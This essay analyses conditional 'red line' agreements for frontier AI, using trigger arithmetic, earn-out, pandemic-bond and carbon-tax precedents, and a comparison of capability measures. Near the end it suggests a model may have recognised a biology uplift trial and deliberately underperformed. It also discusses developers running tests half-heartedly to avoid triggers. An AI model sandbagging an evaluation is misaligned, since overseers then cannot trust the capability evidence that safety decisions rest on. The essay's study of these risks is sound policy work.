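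Another danger is that one side may know more than the other. The same article cites a warning from Guhan Subramanian, a professor of law and business at Harvard, that a homeowner who doubts the builder will meet the deadline may know less than the builder, and end up overpaying through the bonus. An AI developer sees a new model's early results before any outsider does, so it could agree to a trigger that it already knows the model will not meet, or press for a deadline just before the model is due.

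A party should also not be able to steer the result. The Program on Negotiation's *contingent contract* page separates contingencies, which depend on unknown future events, from conditions, which are entirely within the parties' control. A capability trigger has elements of both, because nobody knows exactly what a new model will be able to do, but the developer decides whether to train it, which data to use and how hard to test it. The concerned party should welcome a developer avoiding the trigger by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, but if careless testing misses the capability, that party loses the bet without knowing it. The agreement therefore needs to let the developer change the model but not the test.

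Finally, someone has to enforce the agreement against the party whose forecast was wrong. Susskind calls contingent contracts self-enforcing because the parties don't need to meet again and renegotiate, but a homeowner's contract with a builder also relies on the homeowner holding the final payment and on a court that can enforce the terms. A developer whose forecast about a red line proves wrong still has the model, the staff and the computers, and under a voluntary policy it has made a promise only to itself. Susskind mentions bonds as one form of contingency, and a developer could in principle deposit money that it would forfeit if it ignored a trigger, though the sum would have to be large compared with what a leading model earns.

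Negotiators don't always think of a contingent contract, even when one would help. In *It's a Bet!*, Kray, Lind and Thompson (2005) studied what makes them more likely to. They argued that negotiators reach such agreements through problem-solving, meaning a thorough search for ways to build on their differences. They expected negotiators to do less problem-solving and write fewer contingent agreements when their concern for the relationship with the other side was out of balance with their accountability to someone for the result.

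In the first experiment, Kray and colleagues varied the participants' relationships and the pressure on them to account for themselves, then had them negotiate a deal in which both sides could gain. They recorded whether each pair wrote a contingent agreement and its joint gain. The second experiment, a scenario study, repeated and extended the first. The results of both supported the prediction.

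Talks about AI could easily be out of balance in this way. A company's representative may answer to investors but have no relationship with the campaigner across the table, while two researchers who used to work together may get on well but answer to nobody. The experiments suggest that neither pair is ideal. It might help if the same people met repeatedly and also reported to their own sides, although Kray and colleagues studied whether people write such agreements, not whether they keep them.

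### The acceptance test

For one model and one test, whether a party should prefer a red line to no rule depends on five quantities. The party assigns probability *p* to the model having the dangerous capability. If the model has it, the mitigation prevents harm that the party values at *h*. The mitigation also imposes a burden that the party values at *c*, whether or not the capability is present. The test misses the capability with probability *m* when it is present and gives a false alarm with probability *f* when it is absent.

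There are four possible outcomes, and two of them leave the party where it would have been without a rule: the test misses a real capability, or it correctly stays silent. If the trigger correctly fires, which has probability *p*(1 − *m*), the party gains *h* − *c*. If it fires by mistake, which has probability (1 − *p*)*f*, the party loses *c* for nothing. So the rule is worth

*p*(1 − *m*)(*h* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*fc*

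With a perfect trigger, *m* and *f* are both zero and this reduces to *p*(*h* − *c*). The probability then affects how much the rule is worth but cannot turn a gain into a loss. However much two people disagree about *p*, both will prefer the rule to nothing if each thinks that *p* is above zero and *h* is greater than *c*. This is a precise version of METR's argument that both camps should want such a rule, and it depends heavily on the quality of the test.

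Suppose the mitigation costs each party 10, in arbitrary units. The concerned party puts the chance of the capability at 60 percent and values the mitigation at 100 if the capability is present. The sceptic puts the chance at 5 percent and the value at 30. Mitigating without waiting for a test is worth *ph* − *c*, where *p* is the chance of the capability, *h* is the value of the mitigation if the capability is present, and *c* is the cost of the mitigation.

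| Arrangement | Concerned party | Sceptical party |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigate now | 50 | −8.5 |
| Perfect trigger | 54 | 1 |
| Perfect trigger, but waiting loses a tenth of *h* | 48 | 0.85 |
| 15% misses, 10% false alarms | 45.5 | −0.10 |
| 15% misses, 5% false alarms | 45.7 | 0.38 |

The perfect trigger is the best arrangement in the table for both parties. The concerned party prefers it even to mitigating now, because it avoids mitigation in the 40 percent of cases where the model turns out to be harmless. The sceptic also gains, but much less.

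The sceptic refuses the deal if the test has a 15 percent miss rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, because they expect to gain 0.85 from correct alarms and lose 0.95 to false ones. They would accept if the testers got the false-alarm rate below about 8.9 percent. A more extreme sceptic, who gives the capability only a 1 percent chance, would need a rate below 1.7 percent. The people a conditional deal is supposed to win over therefore need the most accurate test, which is a problem because the best tests of dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive.

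The formula also implies that one percentage point of misses is as bad for the concerned party as 13.5 points of false alarms. For the sceptic, one point of false alarms is as bad as 9.5 points of misses.

The formula also helps predict whether the sceptic will honour the rule once the alarm sounds. With 15 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms, the alarm should raise the sceptic's estimate of the probability that the capability is present from 5 percent to about 31 percent. The mitigation is then worth 0.31 × 30, or about 9.3, which is less than its cost of 10, so the sceptic would still think that mitigating was a mistake. If the false alarm rate were 5 percent instead, the alarm would raise the estimate to 47 percent, and the mitigation would be worth about 14.2.

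The value of the rule is the chance of an alarm multiplied by the mitigation's value, net of its cost, once the alarm has sounded. A sceptic who gains by signing, compared with having no rule, should therefore also gain by complying, provided they still trust the test and *h* and *c* have not changed. If someone signs without doing this calculation because the trigger seems remote, others cannot infer from the signature that they would gain by complying.

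### When waiting is the wrong deal

The concerned party worries instead that a conditional rule may be worse than acting at once. In the table, mitigating now is worth 50 to them, more than either imperfect trigger. If the test had a 10 percent false alarm rate, they would prefer the conditional rule only if it missed fewer than about 7 percent of dangerous models.

Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the trigger is perfect, but a tenth of the benefit is lost because someone copied the model before it fired, or because the developer then needs months to build the safeguards. The rule is then worth 48 to the concerned party, again less than mitigating now. Any loss above about 7 percent of *h* would make mitigating now the better option for them. The sceptic would be barely affected, since the rule would still be worth 0.85 to them.

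So a concerned party could accept everything the sceptic says about the harm false alarms do and still have good reason to argue for mitigation today. The sceptic won't agree to that, which leaves the conditional rule as the concerned party's second choice. A drafter who presents the rule as ideal for both sides will lose the concerned party's trust.

A capability trigger also cannot help sceptics who think the mitigation is a bad idea even if the capability is real. If a sceptic values the mitigation at 8 and it costs 10, even a perfect test leaves them 0.1 worse off. That is the same loss as with the flawed test in the table, but better testing cannot reduce it. These sceptics need a cheaper or more effective mitigation.

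### What the arithmetic leaves out

*h* and *c* are fixed in the formula, but they will probably change between signing and the alarm. A more capable model usually earns more, so delaying its release costs more. With 5 percent false alarms, the sceptic would comply at a cost of 10 but not 15. By the time the cost has risen that far, the concerned party may have spent years relying on the promise.

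The formula also covers only one model. If a developer tests ten harmless models, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent. A sceptic who would accept the rule for each model may find that combined risk hard to justify to the board.

The calculation leaves out strategic behavior. A developer may choose a weak test, and a campaigner may push for a trigger that fires too early, knowing that a false alarm would mostly hurt someone else. The parties may also disagree about *m* and *f*. To measure a miss rate directly, testers would need models that definitely have the capability, and for the worst capabilities such models may not exist yet.

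The most serious omission is the catastrophic tail. A modest-looking *h* of 30 might stand for a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a loss that the sceptic values at 30,000. If the sceptic raises their estimate of that chance to 1 in 500, *h* doubles to 60, and the false alarm rate they would tolerate rises from 8.9 percent to about 22 percent. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 500. Some people would also refuse on principle to assign a finite loss to human extinction, and for them *h* has no usable value. The formula is better for identifying which quantity is blocking a deal than for deciding whether to sign.

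### What each side gets by walking away

The table uses no rule as the baseline, with a value of zero. But a party should compare the red line with what it would get if the talks failed, which may be worth more or less than zero.

Suppose the sceptic is a developer who believes that, without a deal, there is a 10 percent chance that a government will require the mitigation immediately. They would lose 8.5 if that happened, so their expected loss from walking away is 0.85. Their expected loss under the red line with the flawed test is only 0.10, so they should sign. Even a 1.2 percent chance of such a law would be enough. Someone who wants developers to accept conditional rules may therefore achieve more by making regulation credible than by improving the test.

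A signature obtained this way is less reliable. The developer signed a rule it would rather not have, and on the day of the alarm it will still think the mitigation isn't worthwhile. It will comply if the threat of regulation is still there, but if a change of government has removed the threat, it has a reason to try to get out of the agreement. The concerned party needs to know whether the developer signed because of the threat, since if so, the agreement depends on keeping up the pressure.

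People also turn down deals that are better than their alternatives. Tsay and Bazerman report an experiment in which people preferred seven dollars for each side to eight dollars for themselves and ten for the other. A sceptic may feel exploited if the perfect trigger is worth 54 to the other party and 1 to the sceptic, even though the 54 is the other party's estimate and the sceptic thinks it is far too high. This is another reason for the agreement to give the sceptic something if the capability doesn't appear.

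### The objection to compromise as such

Some people on the concerned side think it is wrong to seek an agreement at all. When METR and others began promoting frontier safety policies in 2023, critics objected to calling them a compromise. Compromise is a good way to settle many differences, but residents have no obvious duty to meet a neighbour halfway when the neighbour's experiments might burn down the whole street. To the critics, words like "middle ground" made it seem reasonable to keep building something that its own makers thought might kill everyone.

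Defenders of the policies replied that they had not assumed compromise was the best way forward. They thought support from people with different views counted in a policy's favour but did not settle whether the policy was good. The critics' second argument, which is harder to answer, was that a red line might be no better than having no rule, because people could mistake it for enough. Companies have a stronger incentive to pass tests than to be safe, and if the tests measure the wrong behaviour, a pass makes a dangerous model look safe.

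The acceptance formula leaves out the harm from false reassurance, because it treats a miss as no worse than having no rule. Suppose that each time the test misses a dangerous model, other people drop precautions they would have taken, which does damage worth *s*. The rule is then worth *pms* less. For the concerned party in the example, with 15 percent misses and 10 percent false alarms, *s* would have to be over 500 before having no rule was better. That is more than five times the value of the mitigation itself, which seems a lot. But if the test misses 80 percent of dangerous models, an *s* of 22 is enough. Whether the critics are right therefore depends mainly on how often the tests miss, and someone who thinks current tests can't detect the behaviour that matters has a coherent reason to oppose rules based on them.

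Signing may also take away the concerned party's chance of something better. Suppose they think that a moratorium would be worth 500, and that they have a 10 percent chance of getting one if they refuse to sign and no chance if they sign. Refusing is then worth 50, which is more than the red line with the flawed test (45.5) but less than the one with the perfect trigger (54). If they think that signing would not change the chance of a moratorium, they should sign either one. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can easily disagree about whether signing would change that chance, because this is a judgement about politics.

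A drafter can reduce this drawback by stating in the agreement that signing it does not mean accepting that development below the line is safe, and that signatories remain free to campaign for a moratorium or stricter law. The sceptic may dislike this, particularly if they hoped the deal would end that campaign.

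## How conditional agreements have failed in other fields

Buyers and sellers of companies routinely sign conditional agreements, and the World Bank used one in 2017 to insure poor countries against epidemics. The closest precedent for a red line is a carbon tax that was proposed but never adopted. It was meant to appeal both to climate sceptics and to people alarmed about warming, because each group would expect to like the result.

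### Earn-outs and the buyer's control

An earn-out is a part of a company's price that the buyer pays only if the business meets agreed targets after the sale. It lets a hopeful seller and a doubtful buyer close a deal without agreeing on what the business is worth. SRS Acquiom, which represents sellers after their deals close, reports in *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) that 24 percent of private-company sales outside the life sciences included an earn-out in 2025, up from 17 percent between 2014 and 2022. Among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, the figure was 78 percent.

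Sellers usually receive much less than the maximum earn-out. SRS Acquiom examined 100 deals with earn-outs, all outside the life sciences, that closed between 2021 and mid-2024. Buyers had paid something in 59 percent of the deals, but their payments totaled only 21 percent of the maximum. In nearly 350 life-sciences deals since 2008, sellers received 19 percent of the money attached to milestones that had fallen due.

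These figures don't show that buyers cheat, because sellers who accept an earn-out tend to be optimists, the maximum was never a forecast, and some of the 100 deals may not yet have run their full term. It is also hard to say how often earn-outs end in a dispute. In BRG's *M&A Disputes Report 2026* (2026), more than eight in ten respondents said their firms handled more disputes over mergers and acquisitions in 2025 than in 2024, but that covers disputes of every kind.

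Earn-outs are risky for a seller because the buyer runs the business after the sale. In April 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash, as the law firm Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* recounts. J&J promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached a series of milestones, most importantly clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The robots reached none of them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026), and Auris's former shareholders sued.

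The shareholders' case depended largely on a promise about effort. J&J had agreed to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones, in line with its usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) that this wording prevented J&J from giving the milestones lower priority whenever profits or competition favored doing so. The court upheld most of the lower court's decision that J&J had broken its promise, and its finding of fraud, which rested on a false statement by J&J's chief executive. The final judgment was about $811 million. Selendy Gay (2026), the firm that represented the shareholders, calls it the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history.

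The shareholders lost their claim to the first milestone payment. The agreement tied that payment to one regulatory route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then closed that route for the robot's first use and required a more demanding review. The shareholders argued that J&J had an unwritten duty to go through the harder review. The court disagreed, because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues report in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* that the ruling cut about $300 million from an original award of more than $1 billion.

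Under a red line, an AI developer is in J&J's position. Even if the agreement specifies the test in advance, the developer can run it half-heartedly. One remedy, modeled on the Auris agreement, is for the developer to promise to look for dangerous capabilities with the same skill, staff and computing power that it devotes to its most important commercial products. An outsider can check that promise against the developer's own conduct, which is easier than deciding what counts as "reasonable" testing.

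Even with good wording, the shareholders waited nearly seven years from the sale to the final judgment. Money can largely make up for such a delay, but it could not undo the release of a dangerous model.

### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's agreement did not have this problem, because nobody who stood to gain or lose could control an epidemic. After the Ebola crisis of 2014, the bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, and in July 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to fund it. Investors in such bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens. The riskier class of bonds, which covered Ebola, paid 11.1 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate (World Bank, 2017). Similar contracts called swaps provided another $105 million of cover.

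Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, told an audience that year that when Ebola next appeared, money would go out "with the first case". Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) contrasts his statement with the bonds' terms, which ran to 386 pages.

Ebola broke out in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018. The pandemic bonds had a threshold of 250 deaths for the first $45 million and 750 for a further payment, as Strohecker reported for Reuters. Confirmed deaths had passed the first threshold by that December, according to the deal history in Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*. But the bonds also required a minimum number of deaths in a second country and a fast enough increase in new cases. When the disease crossed into Uganda in June 2019, almost 1,400 people had already died, and the bonds still paid nothing.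 GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* later put the toll at 2,169 and attributed the lack of a payment to too few deaths in any other country.

A World Bank official told Strohecker that the bonds were for cross-border events, so the agreement was working as written. But the bank had created the facility to help stop outbreaks before they became pandemics, and by requiring deaths in two countries, it withheld the money until an outbreak had crossed a border.

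Insurers use the term basis risk for the gap between a measured trigger and the harm it is meant to represent. In Congo there was great harm but no payment under the formula, and a formula can also produce a payment when there is little harm. The facility's designers had expected some of this and included a separate cash window, which Artemis described as almost a tool for minimising basis risk. A steering body could release this money without waiting for the formula's conditions to be met. The window provided $50 million for the outbreak and had provided $11.4 million for an earlier one, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

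COVID-19 did release the bond money. The fact sheet sets out the conditions, in which an "eligible country" is one that can borrow from the World Bank:

| Condition | What COVID-19 had to reach |
|---|---|
| Size | At least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in eligible countries |
| Duration | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Confirmation | More than 20 percent of cases confirmed |
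| Spread | More than one country with at least 20 deaths |
| Growth | Exponential growth of cases in eligible countries |

The World Bank counted the outbreak as starting on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on 24 March. China had passed the threshold for deaths long before then, and Iran had reported more than 20 deaths by the end of February. But on 9 April AIR Worldwide, which did the calculations, found that cases in eligible countries were not growing fast enough. Artemis suggested that the sharp slowdown in China had lowered the growth rate. AIR repeated the calculation a week later and found that the outbreak had met the last condition on 31 March.

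The payout was $195.84 million, shared among 64 of the world's poorest countries. This was the maximum allowed for a coronavirus: all the money in the riskier class and a sixth of the money in the safer one. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, the swaps paid $63.34 million on 24 April and the bonds paid $132.51 million on 15 May.

Whether this was late depends on which countries one considers. The World Bank points out that when COVID-19 met the last condition, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the world total. The facility also received more than the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But it took 107 days from the official start of the outbreak to establish that any money was due, and the bank did not renew the scheme.

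Much of the criticism concerned the growth condition, which *The future of pandemic financing*, from the Centre for Disaster Protection, counts as one of seven criteria. Early case numbers are erratic, so the designers may have chosen a 12-week period for stability. Each extra condition also protects investors from paying out over something minor, but it adds another way to miss a real emergency. If each of seven conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding in a real emergency, and they were independent, all seven would hold only 48 percent of the time. Real conditions overlap, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, each further condition that a sceptic asks to add to a red line makes it more likely to miss a real danger, however reasonable the condition looks by itself.

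The cash window is the part of the scheme most worth copying. Under a red line agreement, a named body could likewise require a limited response when the danger looks real but the evidence does not meet the formal trigger. The sceptical party would worry about the body abusing this power, so the limited response should burden the developer much less than the full mitigation, just as the cash window was much smaller than the bonds.

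### Tying a carbon tax to the temperature

Neither of these agreements set out to reconcile people with opposed views of a danger to the world. Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph in Ontario who is himself a climate sceptic, tried to design one that would. McKitrick (2007), in *Calling the Carbon Bluff*, proposed a tax on carbon dioxide emissions that would rise and fall with the temperature of the tropical troposphere, the lower atmosphere above the tropics. Climate models predicted that greenhouse warming would be especially strong there. Each year the government would set the rate by a formula:

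tax in dollars per tonne of carbon = 20 × *T*

Here *T* is the three-year average temperature minus the 1979–1998 mean, in degrees Celsius. In May 2007, two research teams using satellite data put it at 0.18 and 0.29 degrees. The average of the two gives a starting tax of $4.70.

Someone who trusted the climate models would expect the tropical troposphere to warm by 0.2 to 1.2 degrees a decade, which would add $4 to $24 to the tax every ten years. A sceptic could point out that it had warmed by only about 0.08 degrees over the previous decade, which would add $1.60. If the planet cooled, the tax would fall to zero and could become a subsidy. "If the tax goes up, it ought to have," McKitrick wrote. People on either side who believed their own forecasts would expect the tax to suit them, and only those who did not would expect to lose.

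The most obvious objection is that temperature lags behind emissions, so the gas is already in the air by the time warming raises the tax. McKitrick had three replies. First, the ocean is the slow part of the climate system, and models predict that the tropical troposphere will respond quickly. Second, investors look ahead, so a company planning a power station would consider the tax it expected in ten or twenty years, not today's. Third, McKitrick argued in *Let policy follow science*, published in the Christian Science Monitor, that it is better to learn with a lag than not to learn at all.

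The reply about investors is the most interesting, because it would let a late trigger create an incentive early. *An Evidence-Based Approach to Pricing CO2 Emissions*, a later version of McKitrick's proposal, adds a colleague's idea for a futures market in which companies could buy protection against the tax up to 30 years ahead. The price of that protection would be a public forecast of warming by people with money at stake. But this works only if investors believe that governments will stick to the formula for decades, even when doing so becomes painful. The argument that learning late is better than not learning at all is weaker, since a government could also adjust an ordinary tax as estimates of the damage changed.

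The economist Robert Murphy made a different objection on MasterResource, an energy-policy blog. He argued that the tax has to start low to satisfy sceptics, then jump at the first sign of warming to satisfy people who expect catastrophe. But temperatures fluctuate naturally, so a steep formula would harm the economy after a random warm spell, and a gentle one would do too little if a run of cool years hid the trend. McKitrick answered that averaging temperatures over one to three years would smooth out most of the noise. But a longer average makes the tax respond later, just as the growth condition delayed the pandemic bonds' payout.

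*When Murphy Debates McKitrick, the Temperature Rises* (Murphy, 2010) also reverses McKitrick's proposal, imagining a tax that starts at $100 a tonne and falls each time temperatures lag behind the models. A sceptic who was sure temperatures would lag should accept this too, since the tax would soon shrink, but few would because they would pay heavily while waiting to be proved right. McKitrick's version asked the alarmed party to accept the same kind of wait while emissions continued almost untaxed.

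People also disagreed about which measurement the tax should follow. When McKitrick presented the tax at the House of Lords in 2013, Bryony Worthington, an architect of the UK's Climate Change Act, suggested using Arctic ice instead, and Chris Rapley, a former head of the British Antarctic Survey, suggested the oceans. McKitrick rejected the Arctic as too noisy and the oceans as too slow, according to The Register's *Hitch climate tax to the ACTUAL CLIMATE, says top economist* (2013). Both objections are technically fair, but McKitrick had been arguing since 2007 that the tropical troposphere was warming less than the models predicted, so the other side had reason to be wary of a measure that a sceptic had chosen after seeing the early readings.

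The climate scientist Friederike Otto and colleagues tried to improve on the measure in a 2015 paper, which Curry (2015), in *Embracing uncertainty in climate change policy (!)*, quotes at length. They thought a large volcanic eruption or a natural shift in the Pacific could distort McKitrick's tax for a decade or more, so they proposed an index of the warming that people had caused, which then stood at 0.91 degrees. Countries would cut their emissions in proportion to further warming, reaching a 100 percent cut at 2 degrees. Over the remaining 1.09 degrees, each tenth of a degree would require a further cut of about 9 percentage points. The index is steadier, but calculating it requires separating human from natural warming. Curry, who is more sceptical, objected that the method ignores natural cycles in the oceans, so the two sides were again arguing about the cause of the warming.

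No government adopted McKitrick's tax. The explanations come mainly from commentators, many of them sceptics, so it is hard to know which obstacle mattered most. One obstacle was that McKitrick wanted the tax to replace other climate regulation. In a foreword to the 2013 version, the economist David Henderson wrote that no government showed any sign of taking such an approach seriously. Murphy doubted that Congress, once it had the revenue, would cut the tax if temperatures fell. Tierney (2009), in *Trusting Nature as the Climate Referee*, reported a fear among researchers that climate science would become more politicised if taxes depended on it.

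Some sceptics opposed a carbon tax for reasons that had little to do with temperature. Robert Bradley wrote in reply to Murphy that even a penny a ton was too high, because it would give government a new source of revenue. No formula would have satisfied him. McKitrick also thought the best carbon tax was zero, but a sceptic like him could sign a conditional deal. He liked the formula partly because he expected it to bring the tax to zero.

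Murphy's $100 tax is the most useful part of the episode for a drafter. If the developer doesn't have to do anything until the trigger fires, the red line starts where the sceptic wants it to. The parties could instead begin with some of the mitigation in place and relax it as models pass their tests. Most will probably settle somewhere between the two, but they should negotiate the starting point as openly as the trigger.

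### Comparing the three

| | Earn-outs (the Auris sale) | Pandemic bonds | Temperature-indexed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could influence the outcome | The buyer, who ran the business | Neither the investors nor the donors | No single company or country, beyond its own share of emissions |
| What the trigger measured | Mainly regulatory clearance | Reported cases and deaths, their spread and growth | Temperature in one part of the atmosphere |
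| What the parties cared about | The value of the business | Stopping an epidemic early | The damage from climate change |
| How late it came | Nearly seven years from sale to final judgment | 107 days for COVID-19; never for Ebola in Congo | At least the averaging period, plus any delay in the climate's response |

Earn-outs have the worst problem with control, yet companies use them more than they used to. Buyers and sellers evidently think that a flawed conditional deal is often better than no deal, and a court can order payment when one goes wrong. A red line that failed badly would not be better than none, and a ruling that the trigger should have fired would be of little use once someone had stolen a model's weights or a novice had used the model's advice.

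The bonds and the tax used outside events as triggers. No party could easily manipulate these events, but they made the trigger slower and less closely tied to what the parties cared about. A red line faces the same trade-off. A company's internal tests can give a warning before release, but the company can influence them. Deaths and successful attacks are much harder to manipulate, but a mitigation triggered by them comes too late for the people already harmed.

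## Choosing what the trigger measures

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would cause a catastrophe, so every trigger relies on a proxy. Drafters have at least eight to choose from, from the computing power used to train a model to the damage it has already done. Proxies that give earlier warning tend to be less closely related to danger.

### Karnofsky's criteria

Karnofsky followed the 2024 primer with a paper on which capabilities deserve a red line. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky calls such a capability a tripwire and gives five criteria for choosing one:

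1. It is connected to a plausible threat. A widely available model with the capability, and without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult mitigations. If a quick, cheap measure would do, the developer should adopt it now.
3. Without those mitigations, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looks for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, even after people have reacted to the first incidents.
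4. The description can guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could run within about a year.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

A sceptic may well dispute the first and third criteria, which depend on how much harm would follow. They may also expect the capability to arrive later than the fifth criterion implies, but that doesn't prevent a conditional deal.

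The fourth criterion is the most useful to a drafter. For the novice-weapon line, a limit eval might have the model guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability, since a controlled test differs from the real world. But there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act on it. A cheaper test is worth running if a model must pass it to pass the limit eval.

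Parties who distrust each other need two further criteria. A developer should not be able to lower the reading without also lowering the danger, and people who disagree about the danger should still interpret the result the same way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose similar criteria for defining which work makes AI more capable. The definition should still work when companies relabel their activities, and reasonable experts should largely agree on how it classifies an activity even if they disagree about how useful that activity is. Westover and Sheffield also prefer false alarms to misses, which suits the concerned party but could easily lead the sceptic to reject the trigger.

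### Researchers' doubts about concrete lines

AI researchers disagree about whether any measure can meet these standards. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies or nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they split over whether red lines for it were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

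A forecasting researcher gave the most important objection: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that people fear. Nobody knows how to test for "autonomous self-improvement", but a model could reach a particular score on a coding test without AI research speeding up at all. Others worried that a line could be set so early that it holds back useful work, or too late to help. One researcher at a leading company expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight, because a model would reach it and little would happen. A former company researcher was more favorable, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

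Almost all the participants favoured some form of transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred this to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had raised it. But the two are easy to combine, since compulsory reports could supply the measurements a trigger needs.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers hold their views than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people but did not choose them at random. One author identified the themes, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants into categories for the charts. The interviews also ended before AI took on a much larger part of AI research in 2026.

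### Eight measures compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about which objections each side is most likely to raise.

| Measure | What it records | When it could fire | How a developer could avoid it | Who tends to distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train the model | Before training ends | Find more efficient methods, or improve the model after initial training | Both: small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless |
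| Perplexity | How well the model predicts unseen text | After initial training, before the model becomes an assistant | Change the training data or test format, or rely on later training | Both: it omits later gains, and prediction is not harm |
| Benchmark scores | Performance on set tasks | As soon as the model can take the test | Give the model a small budget or poor tools | Mostly sceptics: models can train for the test |
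| Time horizon | Length of task the model can complete | As soon as the model can take the test | As for benchmarks | Mostly sceptics: the tasks are tidier than real work |
| Uplift trials | How much better people do with the model | Weeks or months after a model exists | Use too few people or too little time | Mostly the concerned: small trials miss real effects |
| AI's share of AI research | How much of the work AI does or leads | Once the company already relies on AI | Reclassify who did the work | Both: the company holds the evidence |
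| Open-world tests | Whether AI can finish a long task in real conditions | After a capable model exists, ideally before many people use it | Choose an unsuitable task, or withhold help with trivial obstacles | Sceptics doubt a single success; the concerned doubt a single failure |
| Real incidents | Harm or near misses | After the event | Fail to look, or blame something else | Mostly the concerned: it comes too late |

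**Computing power.** A limit on training compute does not cover improvements developers make after the initial training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes one such improvement, which comes from letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

A newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have companies disclose how they divide their computing power between research on more capable AI, safety research, customers and other uses, with an independent auditor checking the figures. The companies would then move computing power out of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project (which wrote *AI 2027*), estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of computing power from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. In the full proposal, Dean and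 Larsen (2026) concede that the basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. Because the cap would apply whether or not a model had shown a dangerous capability, it would work better as a mitigation than as a trigger.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what an AI can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who can specify a task precisely enough for a benchmark can also train a model to do it. But a capable AI agent may fail because a website asks it to prove that it is human, or because it reaches a limit on how often it can use a service.

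A developer trying to stay below a trigger wants a low score, but it also wants high scores to help sell its model. A drafter can take advantage of this by basing the trigger on the same benchmarks that the company advertises, run with the same tools and budget. Lowering the score to avoid the trigger would then also make the model look less capable to customers.

An index that combines many benchmarks lasts longer than a single benchmark, because it stays informative as long as some of its tests remain difficult. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. But no particular score corresponds to being able to build a weapon or run a laboratory, so the index is better at showing how fast AI is improving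 than whether a given danger has arrived.

METR's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the post public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

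As models improve, testers need longer tasks and more skilled people to compare the models with, and much of the research work that models cannot yet do is hard to score. The tasks named in an agreement may therefore stop being useful while it is still in force, so the parties should also agree on how to replace them. They need not argue for long over the exact number of hours, because at the current pace doubling the threshold delays the trigger by less than four months.

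An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without the model. A sceptic would probably find a clear positive result harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, but the trials so far have been small. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Anthropic's biology trials with expert participants. Claude Opus 4 improved their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had registered in advance as its threshold. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful.

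These results came without confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 may be noise. The later decline may also be noise, or Opus 4.6 may have recognised the trial and deliberately underperformed. Someone concerned about the risk would want the trigger to take account of the upper end of the plausible range, while a sceptic would look at the lower end. They should agree on how the trigger will treat this range before anyone runs the trial.

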